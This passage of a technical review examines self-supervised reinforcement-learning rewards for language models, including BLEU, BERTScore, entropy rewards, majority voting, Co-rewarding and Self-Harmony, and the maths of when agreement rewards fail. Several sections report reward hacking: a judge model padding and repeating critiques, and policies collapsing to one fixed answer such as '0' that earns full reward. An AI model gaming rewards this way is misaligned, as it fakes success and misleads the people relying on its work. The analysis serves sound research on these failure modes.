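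BLEU has a better record as a reward when the references are good. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU's choices between pairs of chatbot answers with people's choices. With five reference answers from other language models, BLEU picked the answer that people preferred 74.2% of the time. The figure was 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained specifically to predict such choices, and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. Training with GRPO and BLEU as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four instruction-following tests from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with the reward model.

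Those references were mostly better than what the model in training could write, and BLEU depended heavily on their quality. It picked the preferred answer more than 72% of the time with one reference from a strong model such as GPT-4o, but only 60.9% of the time with one from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is worse than choosing by length. PS-GRPO takes its references from the policy itself, so the results in *BLEUBERI* are weak evidence of how well BLEU works there. BLEU also worked poorly in mathematics, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways.

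Models can also learn to exploit how a similarity function treats length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge model to write critiques that resembled human ones. It first rewarded recall, the share of the human points that the model's critiques covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The next reward, F1, also penalized points that people had not made. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its answers became very long while its performance on the task fell. The paper then instructed the program that compared critiques to check for repetition first.

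BLEU discourages both tricks when the reference is fixed. Extra words lower $p_k$, and a repeated phrase earns credit only as many times as it appears in the reference. In PS-GRPO, however, the references change as the policy changes. If every rollout repeats the same phrase ten times, each one matches the others perfectly.

### Comparing meaning with BERTScore

BERTScore is meant to detect when answers agree in different words. It uses BERT to turn each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, matches each token with the most similar one in the other answer, and averages the similarities. In the original evaluation, *BERTScore* (2019), it handled synonyms and changes of word order well but had difficulty with factual errors. It also failed to treat 5 ft 11 in and 1.80 metres as the same height.

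Hamman and colleagues replaced BLEU with BERTScore in the Natural Questions experiment and kept the other settings.

| Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | No training | BLEU-2 reward | BERTScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, same documents | 22.4% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| Agreement in content, same documents | 68.2% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| GPU power | – | 459 W | 629 W |

The gain in content was nearly the same with half the increase in word overlap, and accuracy differed by one point. This supports their argument that PS-GRPO does more than teach the model a stock phrasing. However, every comparison requires running BERT, which raised GPU power by 37%. They consider a language model judge too expensive to use as the similarity function during training.

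The main concern about BERTScore is that small changes in wording can reverse the meaning and barely lower the score. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, found that it gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences that report revenue increases of 2% and 20%. That sounds disastrous for a training reward, but GRPO removes part of the problem. Suppose that in the Canberra example a mismatch scored 0.97 instead of 0. The rewards under the first wording would be 0.9775 for Canberra and 0.9925 for Sydney, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would still give advantages of −1 and +1. Scores that are all close to 1 do no harm as long as they rank the answers correctly. (With a gold-answer term they would matter, because the agreement term would then be very weak by comparison.)

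The ranking is not always correct either. BERTScore rates "Revenue increased by 4%" as closer to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than to the one with 3.56% (0.964). Huang and colleagues tested this more widely by changing one number in a sentence and checking whether BERTScore ranked the nearest value above the farthest. It did for 92% of random changes, but for only 83% of changes made by rules such as adding a digit or shifting a date. When they compared rule-based changes across different sentences, BERTScore ranked 48% correctly, about the same as guessing. A version of BERT with extra training on financial documents did no better. Rollouts usually differ in phrasing as well as numbers, so the figures for a fixed sentence probably overstate how well BERTScore would rank them.

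Other studies found similar weaknesses outside finance:

- *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for harmful edits that leave BERTScore almost unchanged. Swapped numbers, dates and pronouns were among the most common, although they worked on only some of the sentences.
- *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) compares errors in translations of opinionated text. For each of the three measures, the average score after one error that changed the sentiment was within three points of the score after one harmless error.
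- *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier tests in which BERTScore and a related measure dropped for other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high when a sentence was negated.

None of these studies used BERTScore to train a model. In the one experiment that trained a model using PS-GRPO with BERTScore, agreement and accuracy, as scored by the judge, were no lower than with BLEU. But Natural Questions mostly covers general knowledge, and a function that treats 2% and 20% as nearly the same would be riskier for a bank training an assistant on interest rates.

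### Rewarding equally varied vocabulary

The reward that Prabhune and colleagues designed for pairs of male and female prompts uses the Shannon entropy of each answer,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of an answer's tokens that are the token $v$. The reward combines two scores, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R = w\,H_{\text{norm}} + (1-w)\left(1 - \frac{|H_{\text{male}} - H_{\text{female}}|}{\text{largest gap}}\right)$$

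The first term, which they call helpfulness, rewards high entropy. The second, stability, rewards a small entropy gap between answers to the male and female versions of a question. They consider both terms necessary because a model could otherwise close the gap by giving everyone a short, empty answer.

Their stability formula averages the gap over a group of question pairs. If every completion in a GRPO group received the same average, subtracting the group's mean reward would cancel it, and only helpfulness would affect training. The stability term can therefore affect training only if the program calculates a separate gap for each completion.

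They trained Llama-3.2-1B for 250 steps, with six completions per prompt, on questions about jobs and investment from forums such as Reddit and Quora. The gap in average entropy between men and women shrank on investment questions, as it had on job questions. The averages were 4.35 for men and 4.56 for women before training, and 4.45 and 4.48 afterwards.

Prabhune and colleagues describe the original gaps as significant, but neither the job gap nor the investment gap (p = 0.16) met the usual threshold of 0.05. They also tested 51 questions separately. Before training, the gap was significant for two job questions and one investment question. Afterwards, it was significant for no job questions and two investment questions, both of them new. With 51 tests at that threshold, two or three significant results would be expected by chance alone. One job question had a gap that is harder to attribute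 to chance (p = 0.0005), and training shrank it, but overall there was little inconsistency of this kind to remove.

Closing the gap would not make the advice match either. "Buy bonds not shares" and "buy shares not bonds" use the same four words once each, so both have an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and the pair would earn the full stability score. Conversely, a short answer and a long one can recommend the same thing and have very different entropies. The helpfulness term has a related flaw, since a list of unrelated words with no repeats has the highest entropy possible for its length.

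Earlier work by the same researchers shows that answers can differ in ways entropy doesn't measure. In *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025), they compared four models' answers to male and female versions of the same kind of question. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed no significant gap in entropy on job questions (p = 0.60). But when GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair contained more information, it chose the male version in 70.5% of pairs and the female version in 25.6%. In one example, the jobs Llama 3 suggested to men had higher median salaries.

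The 70.5% may be somewhat too high, because the program always showed GPT-4o the male version first, and judge models can favour the first answer they see. Order can't explain the whole result, since GPT-4o saw GPT-3.5's answers in the same order and chose the male version in only 46.5% of pairs. The entropy figures are also uncertain, because the paper's text describes a calculation over words while its pseudocode uses characters, which would reveal even less about content.

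Prabhune and colleagues did not repeat the judge's comparison after training with their reward, and they acknowledge that entropy may not capture the kind of consistency users care about. They also did not measure accuracy. Many of the questions have no single correct answer, but a judge could have checked the advice for false statements about salaries, qualifications or pension rules.

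## Rewarding answers that match a vote taken on another wording

Whole answers are hard to compare because two texts can share most of their words and still contradict each other. In mathematics and multiple-choice science, only the final number, expression or letter needs to match. A program can extract this final answer from each rollout and use the most common one as a pseudo-label. Co-rewarding and Self-Harmony build on a method that counts votes on one wording of each question, and extend it to two wordings.

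### A vote on one wording

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, but without their answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled $N = 64$ rollouts for each question. If $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $i$, the pseudo-label and the reward are

$$y^\star = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{I}[a_i = y^\star]$$

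where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All 64 rollouts voted, but to save computation only 32 of them went into the GRPO update. The program holds a new vote each time it returns to a question, so the pseudo-labels can improve along with the model.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each of four tests. MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024 contain competition mathematics problems, and AIME is the hardest of the three. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four answer options. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers before and after training.

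| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small in science, where one model got slightly worse. Training did more than make each model repeat its original majority answers. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests it had not trained on.

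Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH500 problems, the average length of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Before training, the model probably reached the limit on many problems without stating an answer. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

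Zuo and colleagues also try to explain why TTRL works on AIME, where the vote is usually wrong. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was correct on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the gold answer would have produced. They call this a "lucky hit". Most rollouts were wrong in different ways, so they didn't match the wrong pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of 0.

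The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards were. The untrained model got about 13% of its answers right, so giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Suppose that, out of 32 rollouts, five give the wrong majority answer, four give the correct answer and 23 give various other wrong answers. The 23 correctly get 0, but so do the four correct rollouts, and only the five with the majority answer have a positive advantage. GRPO therefore makes the correct answer less likely, along with the 23 scattered errors. Most of the progress on AIME probably came from questions on which the vote was right.

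Sampling more rollouts doesn't fix the majority vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors that come from the model's own distribution from errors due to chance in a small sample. If a model gives one wrong answer 70% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, the correct answer wins a vote of eight rollouts about 13% of the time, with ties broken at random, and a vote of 64 less than 0.1% of the time.

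In small groups, an answer's reward still depends heavily on which other answers happen to be sampled. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one correct and one incorrect answer from Qwen3-8B and placed each in 100 groups, each time with 15 newly sampled answers. Under both TTRL and Self-Harmony, the reward for the same answer varied substantially from group to group.

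### Swapping the votes between two wordings

A different wording may change which answer is most common, which more sampling cannot do. Co-rewarding-I, the version of Co-rewarding that uses paraphrases, takes one vote on the original question and another on a rephrased version. It then uses each result as the pseudo-label for the other wording. If $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are the final answers to the original and the rephrased question, and $G$ is the number of rollouts for each, the two votes are

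$$y_v = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbb{I}[a_i = a], \qquad y'_v = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbb{I}[a'_i = a]$$

and the rewards are

$$r_i = \mathbb{I}[a_i = y'_v], \qquad r'_i = \mathbb{I}[a'_i = y_v]$$

The program computes advantages separately for each wording and trains on both. An answer that is popular under one wording gets no reward there unless it wins the vote on the other. The pseudo-label still comes from the model's own answers, and *DE-Venus* (2026) points out that its correctness depends on how good and varied those answers are.

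Zhang and colleagues used eight rollouts per wording. Unlike Zuo and colleagues, they trained mainly on separate problems, either the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset or DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH500. The last column shows accuracy when the same model was rewarded for matching gold answers.

| Model | Training set | Untrained | Majority vote, one wording | Co-rewarding-I | Gold answers |
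|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 72.4% | 79.8% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 71.2% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 39.2% | 46.8% | 50.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO-14k | 72.4% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO-14k | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DAPO-14k | 39.2% | 42.8% | 46.0% | 49.4% |

When the models trained on MATH, Co-rewarding-I beat the single-wording vote by 1.4 to 3.4 points and came close to or exceeded the results of training on gold answers. With Co-rewarding-I, Qwen3-8B also did better on the school problems of GSM8K (93.7% against 89.8%) and on AMC (51.2% against 49.1%), but slightly worse on AIME (15.1% against 15.8%). On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, it scored 60.0% against 56.9%, though Qwen3-4B lost about a point there.

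The comparison with majority voting is more informative than the comparison with the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-8B at 27.8% on GSM8K, whereas the Self-Harmony paper reports 84.8% for the same model. Prompts, sampling settings and how the final answer is extracted can evidently affect scores more than any of these training methods.

#### How much the swap contributes

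Co-rewarding-I trains on twice as many wordings as single-wording voting and also swaps the votes. To separate the effects of these two changes, Zhang and colleagues trained models by ordinary majority vote on the pooled original and rephrased questions.

| Model and test | Original wording only | Pooled wordings | Co-rewarding-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 89.8% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
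| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.8% | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 78.8% | 80.5% | 79.5% |

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, nearly all the gain came from the extra wordings. On MATH500 the swap added one point, or five questions out of 500, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a score near 80% on a test of that size. For Llama, the swap raised accuracy on one test and lowered it on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the swap plays a key role in preventing collapse, in which accuracy falls sharply during training while the agreement reward stays high. The swap may help prevent collapse, but these final scores are only weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

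The advantage also depends on a strong paraphraser. When Qwen3-32B wrote the paraphrases, Qwen3-8B reached 81.2% on MATH500. With a paraphraser of its own size, it reached 79.2%, slightly below ordinary voting on the original wording, though it kept most of its lead on GSM8K. Qwen3-1.7B produced usable paraphrases for only 2,060 of the 7,500 problems, and the model trained on them scored 78.2%.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy without increasing the number of questions it can solve. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the 83 unlabelled questions of AMC and tested it on the same questions. Its average accuracy rose from 20.9% to 52.9%, compared with 50.9% for majority voting, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 86.8% to 84.3%.

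#### Stable on MATH, collapsed on DAPO-14k

Zhang and colleagues tracked each model during training on 5,000 separate MATH problems. Single-wording voting collapsed on both training sets, while Co-rewarding-I remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. The majority voting scores in the table above don't show how serious a collapse can be, at least for Qwen3-4B trained on DAPO-14k. Its 73.4% comes from before the collapse, and it scored 2.8% afterwards.

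They suggest that Co-rewarding-I did better on MATH because the paraphrases there differed more from the originals. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored the changes. Rephrasing raised sentence complexity by 9.1% on MATH and 4.2% on DAPO-14k, and vocabulary complexity by 4.8% and about 2%. Background detail increased almost equally, by 4.9% and 4.7%.

With only two datasets, other differences between them could explain the result equally well. DAPO-14k also seems to be hard for these models. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took pseudo-labels from an untrained, frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, and only about a quarter of its majority answers on DAPO-14k were correct. When most votes are wrong, swapping them mostly exchanges one wrong label for another. Whatever the explanation, a developer can't assume that adding a second wording will prevent collapse on a new set of questions.

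### Choosing an answer that is common under both wordings

In Self-Harmony, Wang and colleagues combine the two counts instead of swapping the winners. If $\hat p_0(a)$ and $\hat p_1(a)$ are the shares of rollouts that give answer $a$ to the original and the rewritten question, the pseudo-label for both is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

$$H(a) = \frac{2}{1/\hat p_0(a) + 1/\hat p_1(a)}$$

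with $H(a) = 0$ if either share is 0.

The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller share, so an answer needs reasonable support under both wordings to win. It can also be written as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(\hat p_0 + \hat p_1) - \frac{(\hat p_0 - \hat p_1)^2}{\hat p_0 + \hat p_1}\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary sum of the votes. The second is a penalty that grows with the difference between the two wordings.

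Suppose a program samples ten rollouts for each wording of a question. The correct answer is C, and the model also gives two wrong answers, W1 and W2.

| Answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| W1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.175 |
| W2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

W1 wins the summed vote, but C has the highest harmonic mean, even though it doesn't win under either wording. Rewarding C gives each of the three correct rollouts on wording 1 an advantage of +1.53, and each of the seven W1 rollouts −0.65.

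Co-rewarding-I would do worse on the same rollouts. It would use W2 as the pseudo-label for wording 1, where no rollout gives that answer, so every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. For wording 2, the pseudo-label would be W1, so the single W1 rollout there would get an advantage of +3 and the correct rollouts would become less likely.

Now suppose W1 has a share of 0.5 under both wordings and C still has 0.3. The harmonic mean is 0.5 for W1 and 0.3 for C, so Self-Harmony chooses W1, the wrong answer, as do the summed vote and Co-rewarding-I. None of these rules can distinguish a correct answer from an error that the model makes under both wordings.

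The harmonic mean can also discard a correct answer by chance, because an answer that never appears under one wording scores zero. A correct answer with a 10% probability under one wording will be missing from all 16 rollouts for that wording about 19% of the time, however common it is under the other. This is most likely to happen on hard questions.

### The assumption and the theorem behind the harmonic mean

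Self-Harmony relies on an assumption about how models make mistakes. If $x$ and $x'$ are two wordings with the same meaning, the correct answer $C$ should have about the same probability under both,

$$p(C \mid x) = p(C \mid x')$$

while the probabilities of wrong answers should change with the wording.

Wang and colleagues' data support only a weaker version of this assumption. For several models, they found that correct answers were more likely to survive rewriting, much as Elazar and colleagues had found with BERT. Correct answers are therefore more stable on average, but not equally probable under every wording. GPT-4o's lower accuracy on the rewrites also suggests that wording affects the probability of a correct answer. *Timbre* (2026) notes that the theory depends on the stronger assumption, and proposes a weighted harmonic rule that can be derived without it.

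To justify the rule, Wang and colleagues start from an objective based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $Z_a$ record whether the model's answer $A$ is $a$, and let $X$ be the wording. The objective is

$$J(a) = I(Z_a; A) - 2\, I(Z_a; X)$$

The first term rewards answers that the model gives often, as long as their average probability is below one half. The second penalizes answers whose probability depends on the wording. If $\bar p$ is the average of the two probabilities and $\delta$ is half their difference, the objective is approximately

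$$J(a) \approx h(\bar p) - \frac{\delta^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}, \qquad h(\bar p) = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

The proof then simplifies the penalty to $\delta^2/\bar p$ and replaces $h(\bar p)$ with $\bar p$, on the grounds that both increase when $\bar p$ is below one half. The result, $\bar p - \delta^2/\bar p$, is exactly the harmonic mean. Without the penalty, the same derivation gives the ordinary summed vote.

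The theorem requires that each answer's probabilities under the two wordings add up to less than 1, that the winning answer's two probabilities are not too unequal, and that both wordings carry equal weight. The error with probability 0.5 under each wording just fails the first condition. An error with probability 0.45 under each wording meets it and still beats a correct answer with probability 0.3.

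The proof also has a gap. Replacing $h(\bar p)$ with $\bar p$ changes the size of one term relative to the other, which can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 under both wordings, and a wrong answer has 0.6 under one and 0.25 under the other. This example satisfies the assumption, because the correct answer is more stable than the wrong one. The original objective scores the correct answer higher, by 0.61 to 0.55, but the harmonic mean scores the wrong answer higher, by 0.35 to 0.30.

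The harmonic mean may still be a good rule of thumb, though experiments support it better than the theorem does. Wang and colleagues compared it with the full objective as a selection rule, using Qwen3-4B on four groups of mathematics problems, and the harmonic mean did better on all four. On problems that the model originally got right without much confidence, the harmonic mean led to 93.3% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for the full objective and 90.8% for the summed vote.

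### Results for Self-Harmony in mathematics and science

Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks. They used 16 rollouts per wording on most tests and 32 on AMC and AIME, and gave the single-wording methods the same total number of rollouts. If another method's accuracy peaked and then fell significantly, they reported the peak, but they always reported Self-Harmony's final score. Matching the rollout totals and reporting the peaks both make the comparison fairer to the other methods.

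| Model and test | Untrained | Majority vote, one wording | Co-rewarding-I | Self-Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | 42.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 60.2% | 75.8% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 66.8% | 79.0% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 39.8% | 46.4% | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 41.5% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 20.3% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
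| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 16.8% | 36.5% | 24.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 33.4% | 39.3% | 24.4% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPQA | 3.0% | 22.3% | 19.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 14.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 28.9% |

They report that Self-Harmony came first in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and test, and that none of its training runs failed. Three of the 28 were ties, and in another, Qwen3-8B on AMC, it led majority voting by 59.04% to 59.03%. Its leads were clearer with the smallest Qwen model and the two Llama models.

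As with TTRL, each model trained on the questions of the test it then took, without the gold answers. The scores therefore measure improvement on familiar questions and don't show how the model would do on new ones. Training with gold answers is also a poor comparison in this setting. Qwen3-8B scored 93.4% on GPQA after Wang and colleagues rewarded it for matching the test's gold answers, which probably reflects memorization more than scientific ability.

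Results can vary more between implementations than between methods. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH500, Wang and colleagues report 46.4% after majority-vote training, whereas Zuo and colleagues report 61.6%. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 52.1% for the same model, with the same 64 votes and 32 training rollouts as Zuo and colleagues. Comparisons across papers are therefore weak evidence, and so is a lead of one or two points within one paper.

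#### What the selection rule adds

The comparison with single-wording voting combines the effects of the Reframer, which writes the second wording, and the harmonic mean. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the harmonic mean by keeping the Reframer and changing only the rule that picks the pseudo-label.

| MATH500 | Each wording uses its own majority | Wordings swap majorities | Harmonic mean |
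|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 78.4% | 79.8% |

The harmonic mean added 1.2 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one. Swapping the majorities, as Co-rewarding-I does, was slightly worse than not swapping, but Zhang and colleagues found that swapping was one point better for Qwen3-8B. Both differences are small enough to be noise, so it is unclear whether swapping helps.

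A further experiment seems to show that the harmonic mean corrects the model's confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues selected problems on which, by their description, more than half of Qwen3-4B's rollouts had agreed on a wrong answer. They report that 79.7% of Self-Harmony's pseudo-labels on these problems were correct, compared with 65.6% for majority voting.

These numbers don't fit the description. If the majority was wrong on every selected problem, majority voting should have produced almost no correct labels. In a related test without any training, the majority vote of 32 rollouts was right on 75.8% of the same group. The model therefore can't reliably prefer a wrong answer on most of these problems. The experiment provides little evidence about cases where it does, which is where a second wording would be most useful.

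#### Why Co-rewarding did badly on GPQA

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Co-rewarding did far worse than majority voting on GPQA with two of the five models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both scored 24.4% with Co-rewarding, when random guessing on four-option questions would give 25%. With majority voting they scored 36.5% and 39.3%. Co-rewarding also left Qwen3-8B nine points below its untrained score. With the other three models, Co-rewarding was one to three points behind majority voting.

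The paraphrases may be the cause. Wang and colleagues used smaller models to write them than Zhang and colleagues did, but kept Zhang and colleagues' prompt, which describes the question as a maths problem and tells the model to use a new real-world scenario. A word problem about trains can be rewritten about buses without changing the answer, but changing the substance in a chemistry question usually changes its answer. In a multiple-choice question, the options must also keep their meaning and order.

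Self-Harmony's Reframer had similar trouble, turning one multiple-choice question about quantum matrices into a riddle about a theatre director and leaving out the options. Under Co-rewarding, such a rewrite supplies the only label for the original question, whereas Self-Harmony's harmonic mean still counts the votes on the original wording. That may be why Self-Harmony scored close to or above majority voting on GPQA.

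## When agreement leads to the truth and when it reinforces an error

PS-GRPO, Co-rewarding and Self-Harmony compute their rewards differently, but all three make one answer to a question more common and the others rarer. A simplified model of training on a single question shows which answer becomes dominant, and what must be true of a language model's mistakes for that answer to be correct. Four papers from 2026 study what the simplified model leaves out, mainly random sampling and the effect of training on many questions at once.

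### Which answer takes over

Suppose answer $a$ has probability $p_a$ under one wording of a question and $q_a$ under another. A rollout earns 1 if it matches a rollout drawn at random from the other wording and 0 otherwise, as in PS-GRPO with two wordings and exact matching. The expected reward for answer $a$ under the first wording is then $q_a$, its probability under the second, and the average reward under the first wording is $\sum_b p_b q_b$. If each answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its reward is above or below that average, then

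$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\Big(q_a - \sum_b p_b q_b\Big)$$

where $t$ is training time. The second wording follows the same equation with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how fast the probabilities under a wording move but not which of them rise. The equation also appears in evolutionary biology, where it describes how a type that reproduces faster than average spreads through a population.

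If the wording makes no difference, $p$ and $q$ are the same, and for any two answers

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = p_a - p_b$$

The more common of two answers always gains on the other, so the answer that is most common at the start wins, even without a majority. The table shows two invented questions that a model initially answers correctly 30% of the time.

| Starting probabilities | Average reward | Correct answer changes at rate | Largest error changes at rate | Winner |
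|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.30, seven errors at 0.10 each | 0.16 | +0.042 | −0.006 | Correct answer |
| Correct 0.30, a misconception at 0.45, five errors at 0.05 each | 0.305 | −0.0015 | +0.065 | Misconception |

On the first question, the model is usually wrong, but rewarding agreement corrects it because the errors are divided among seven different answers. On the second, rewarding agreement reinforces the misconception until it displaces the correct answer. The probability of the correct answer hardly falls at first because its reward of 0.30 is almost equal to the average. It falls faster once the misconception has become more common and raised the average, so accuracy gives little early warning.

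Two wordings can also favour different answers. Suppose only two answers are possible, and let $p$ and $q$ now stand for the probability of the correct one under each wording. The equations become

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

The correct answer gains probability under each wording if it is more likely than not under the other. These equations keep the ratio of $p(1-p)$ to $q(1-q)$ constant during training, so the answer with the larger combined starting probability takes over both wordings. This is the correct answer if $p + q$ starts above 1, and the error if it starts below 1.

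Suppose the probability of the correct answer starts at 0.8 under the first wording and 0.3 under the second. The first probability initially falls to 0.74 while the second rises to 0.5, and then both rise towards 1. If they start at 0.6 and 0.3, the first falls to 0.5 while the second reaches only 0.32, and then both fall towards 0. In this case, the second wording makes the model lose an answer that it originally got right more often than not under the first. Co-rewarding has the same dividing line between these two outcomes if it samples enough rollouts for each vote to pick the more common answer.

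### Any fixed answer earns full reward

The average reward $\sum_a p_a q_a$ can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when the policy puts all its probability on the same answer under both wordings. That answer doesn't have to be correct, so a policy that replies "0" to every question earns the same maximum reward as one that answers every question correctly. For 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, ways to settle on one answer per question, and all of them earn full reward even though only one is entirely right.

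The model also cannot recover from a wrong consensus, because an occasional correct rollout matches almost no other rollouts and earns the lowest reward in its group. When an error has a probability near 1 under both wordings, the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the error's falls at a rate of about 1, so the correct answer's probability decays exponentially.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the same example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. They state the general danger as a proposition about majority voting. Rewarding the most frequent sampled answer drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, and if that answer is wrong, the policy receives the reward without solving the problem. The proposition concerns one prompt at a time and does not estimate how often the most likely answer is wrong.

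To avoid this outcome, the new reward favours chains of reasoning whose intermediate steps already point to their own final answer rather than to the answers of other rollouts. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, an average of 82% of the steps in correct responses favoured the final answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. But when every rollout gives the same answer, the steps have no rival answer to point to, so every chain earns the maximum reward. A separate bonus for less predictable text is meant to keep the policy away from that state. In the paper's main results, the new reward beat majority voting by less than half a point on MATH500 with each of three models, so the collapse that the proposition predicts had little effect on those scores.

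### Whether errors change with the wording

The best argument for using paraphrases is that errors may depend on the wording while correct answers do not. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time under each of two wordings. The first wording leads to one misreading 60% of the time, the second leads to a different misreading 60% of the time, and the remaining answers never match. Only correct rollouts can then match an answer under the other wording, so errors receive no reward. Correct rollouts receive 0.3 on average, compared with 0.09 across all rollouts. Training therefore favors the correct answer, whereas a majority vote on either wording alone would have rewarded a misreading.

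On average, correct answers survive rewording more often than wrong ones, as Wang and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues found. But these averages combine easy and hard questions, which can make agreement look safer than it is. Suppose a model gets 80 easy questions right 95% of the time and repeats one misconception 80% of the time on 20 hard ones, whatever the wording, and that each question has only one wrong answer. A correct answer then recurs under a second wording 91% of the time and a wrong one 65% of the time, yet the agreement reward favours the misconception on every one of the 20 hard questions. Whether agreement leads to the truth depends on whether the correct answer is more stable than its main rival on the same question.

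In Self-Harmony's training runs, Wang and colleagues also found that the pseudo-labels were much more accurate on the easier of the MATH dataset's five difficulty levels. At level 3, their accuracy settled at around 80 to 85%, so training rewarded a wrong answer on roughly one problem in six, even with two wordings and the harmonic mean.

Errors recur across wordings when their cause has little to do with wording. If many web pages attribute an invention to the wrong person, a model trained on them will probably name that person however someone asks. A model can also make a systematic reasoning error, such as treating a 20% price cut followed by a 20% increase as restoring the original price. It will then make the same mistake about shirts, phones and train tickets. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the percentages that lead to the mistake.

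Faghih and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1 suggest how common this may be. For 50.8% of the SimpleQA questions and 14.3% of the TruthfulQA questions, no wording produced a correct answer. Some of these failures were refusals or different wrong answers rather than one shared error, but comparing wordings would still have offered no correct answer to reward. Random sampling during training might occasionally produce one, but it would have to compete with the model's usual answer.

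### The earlier debate about consistency and truth

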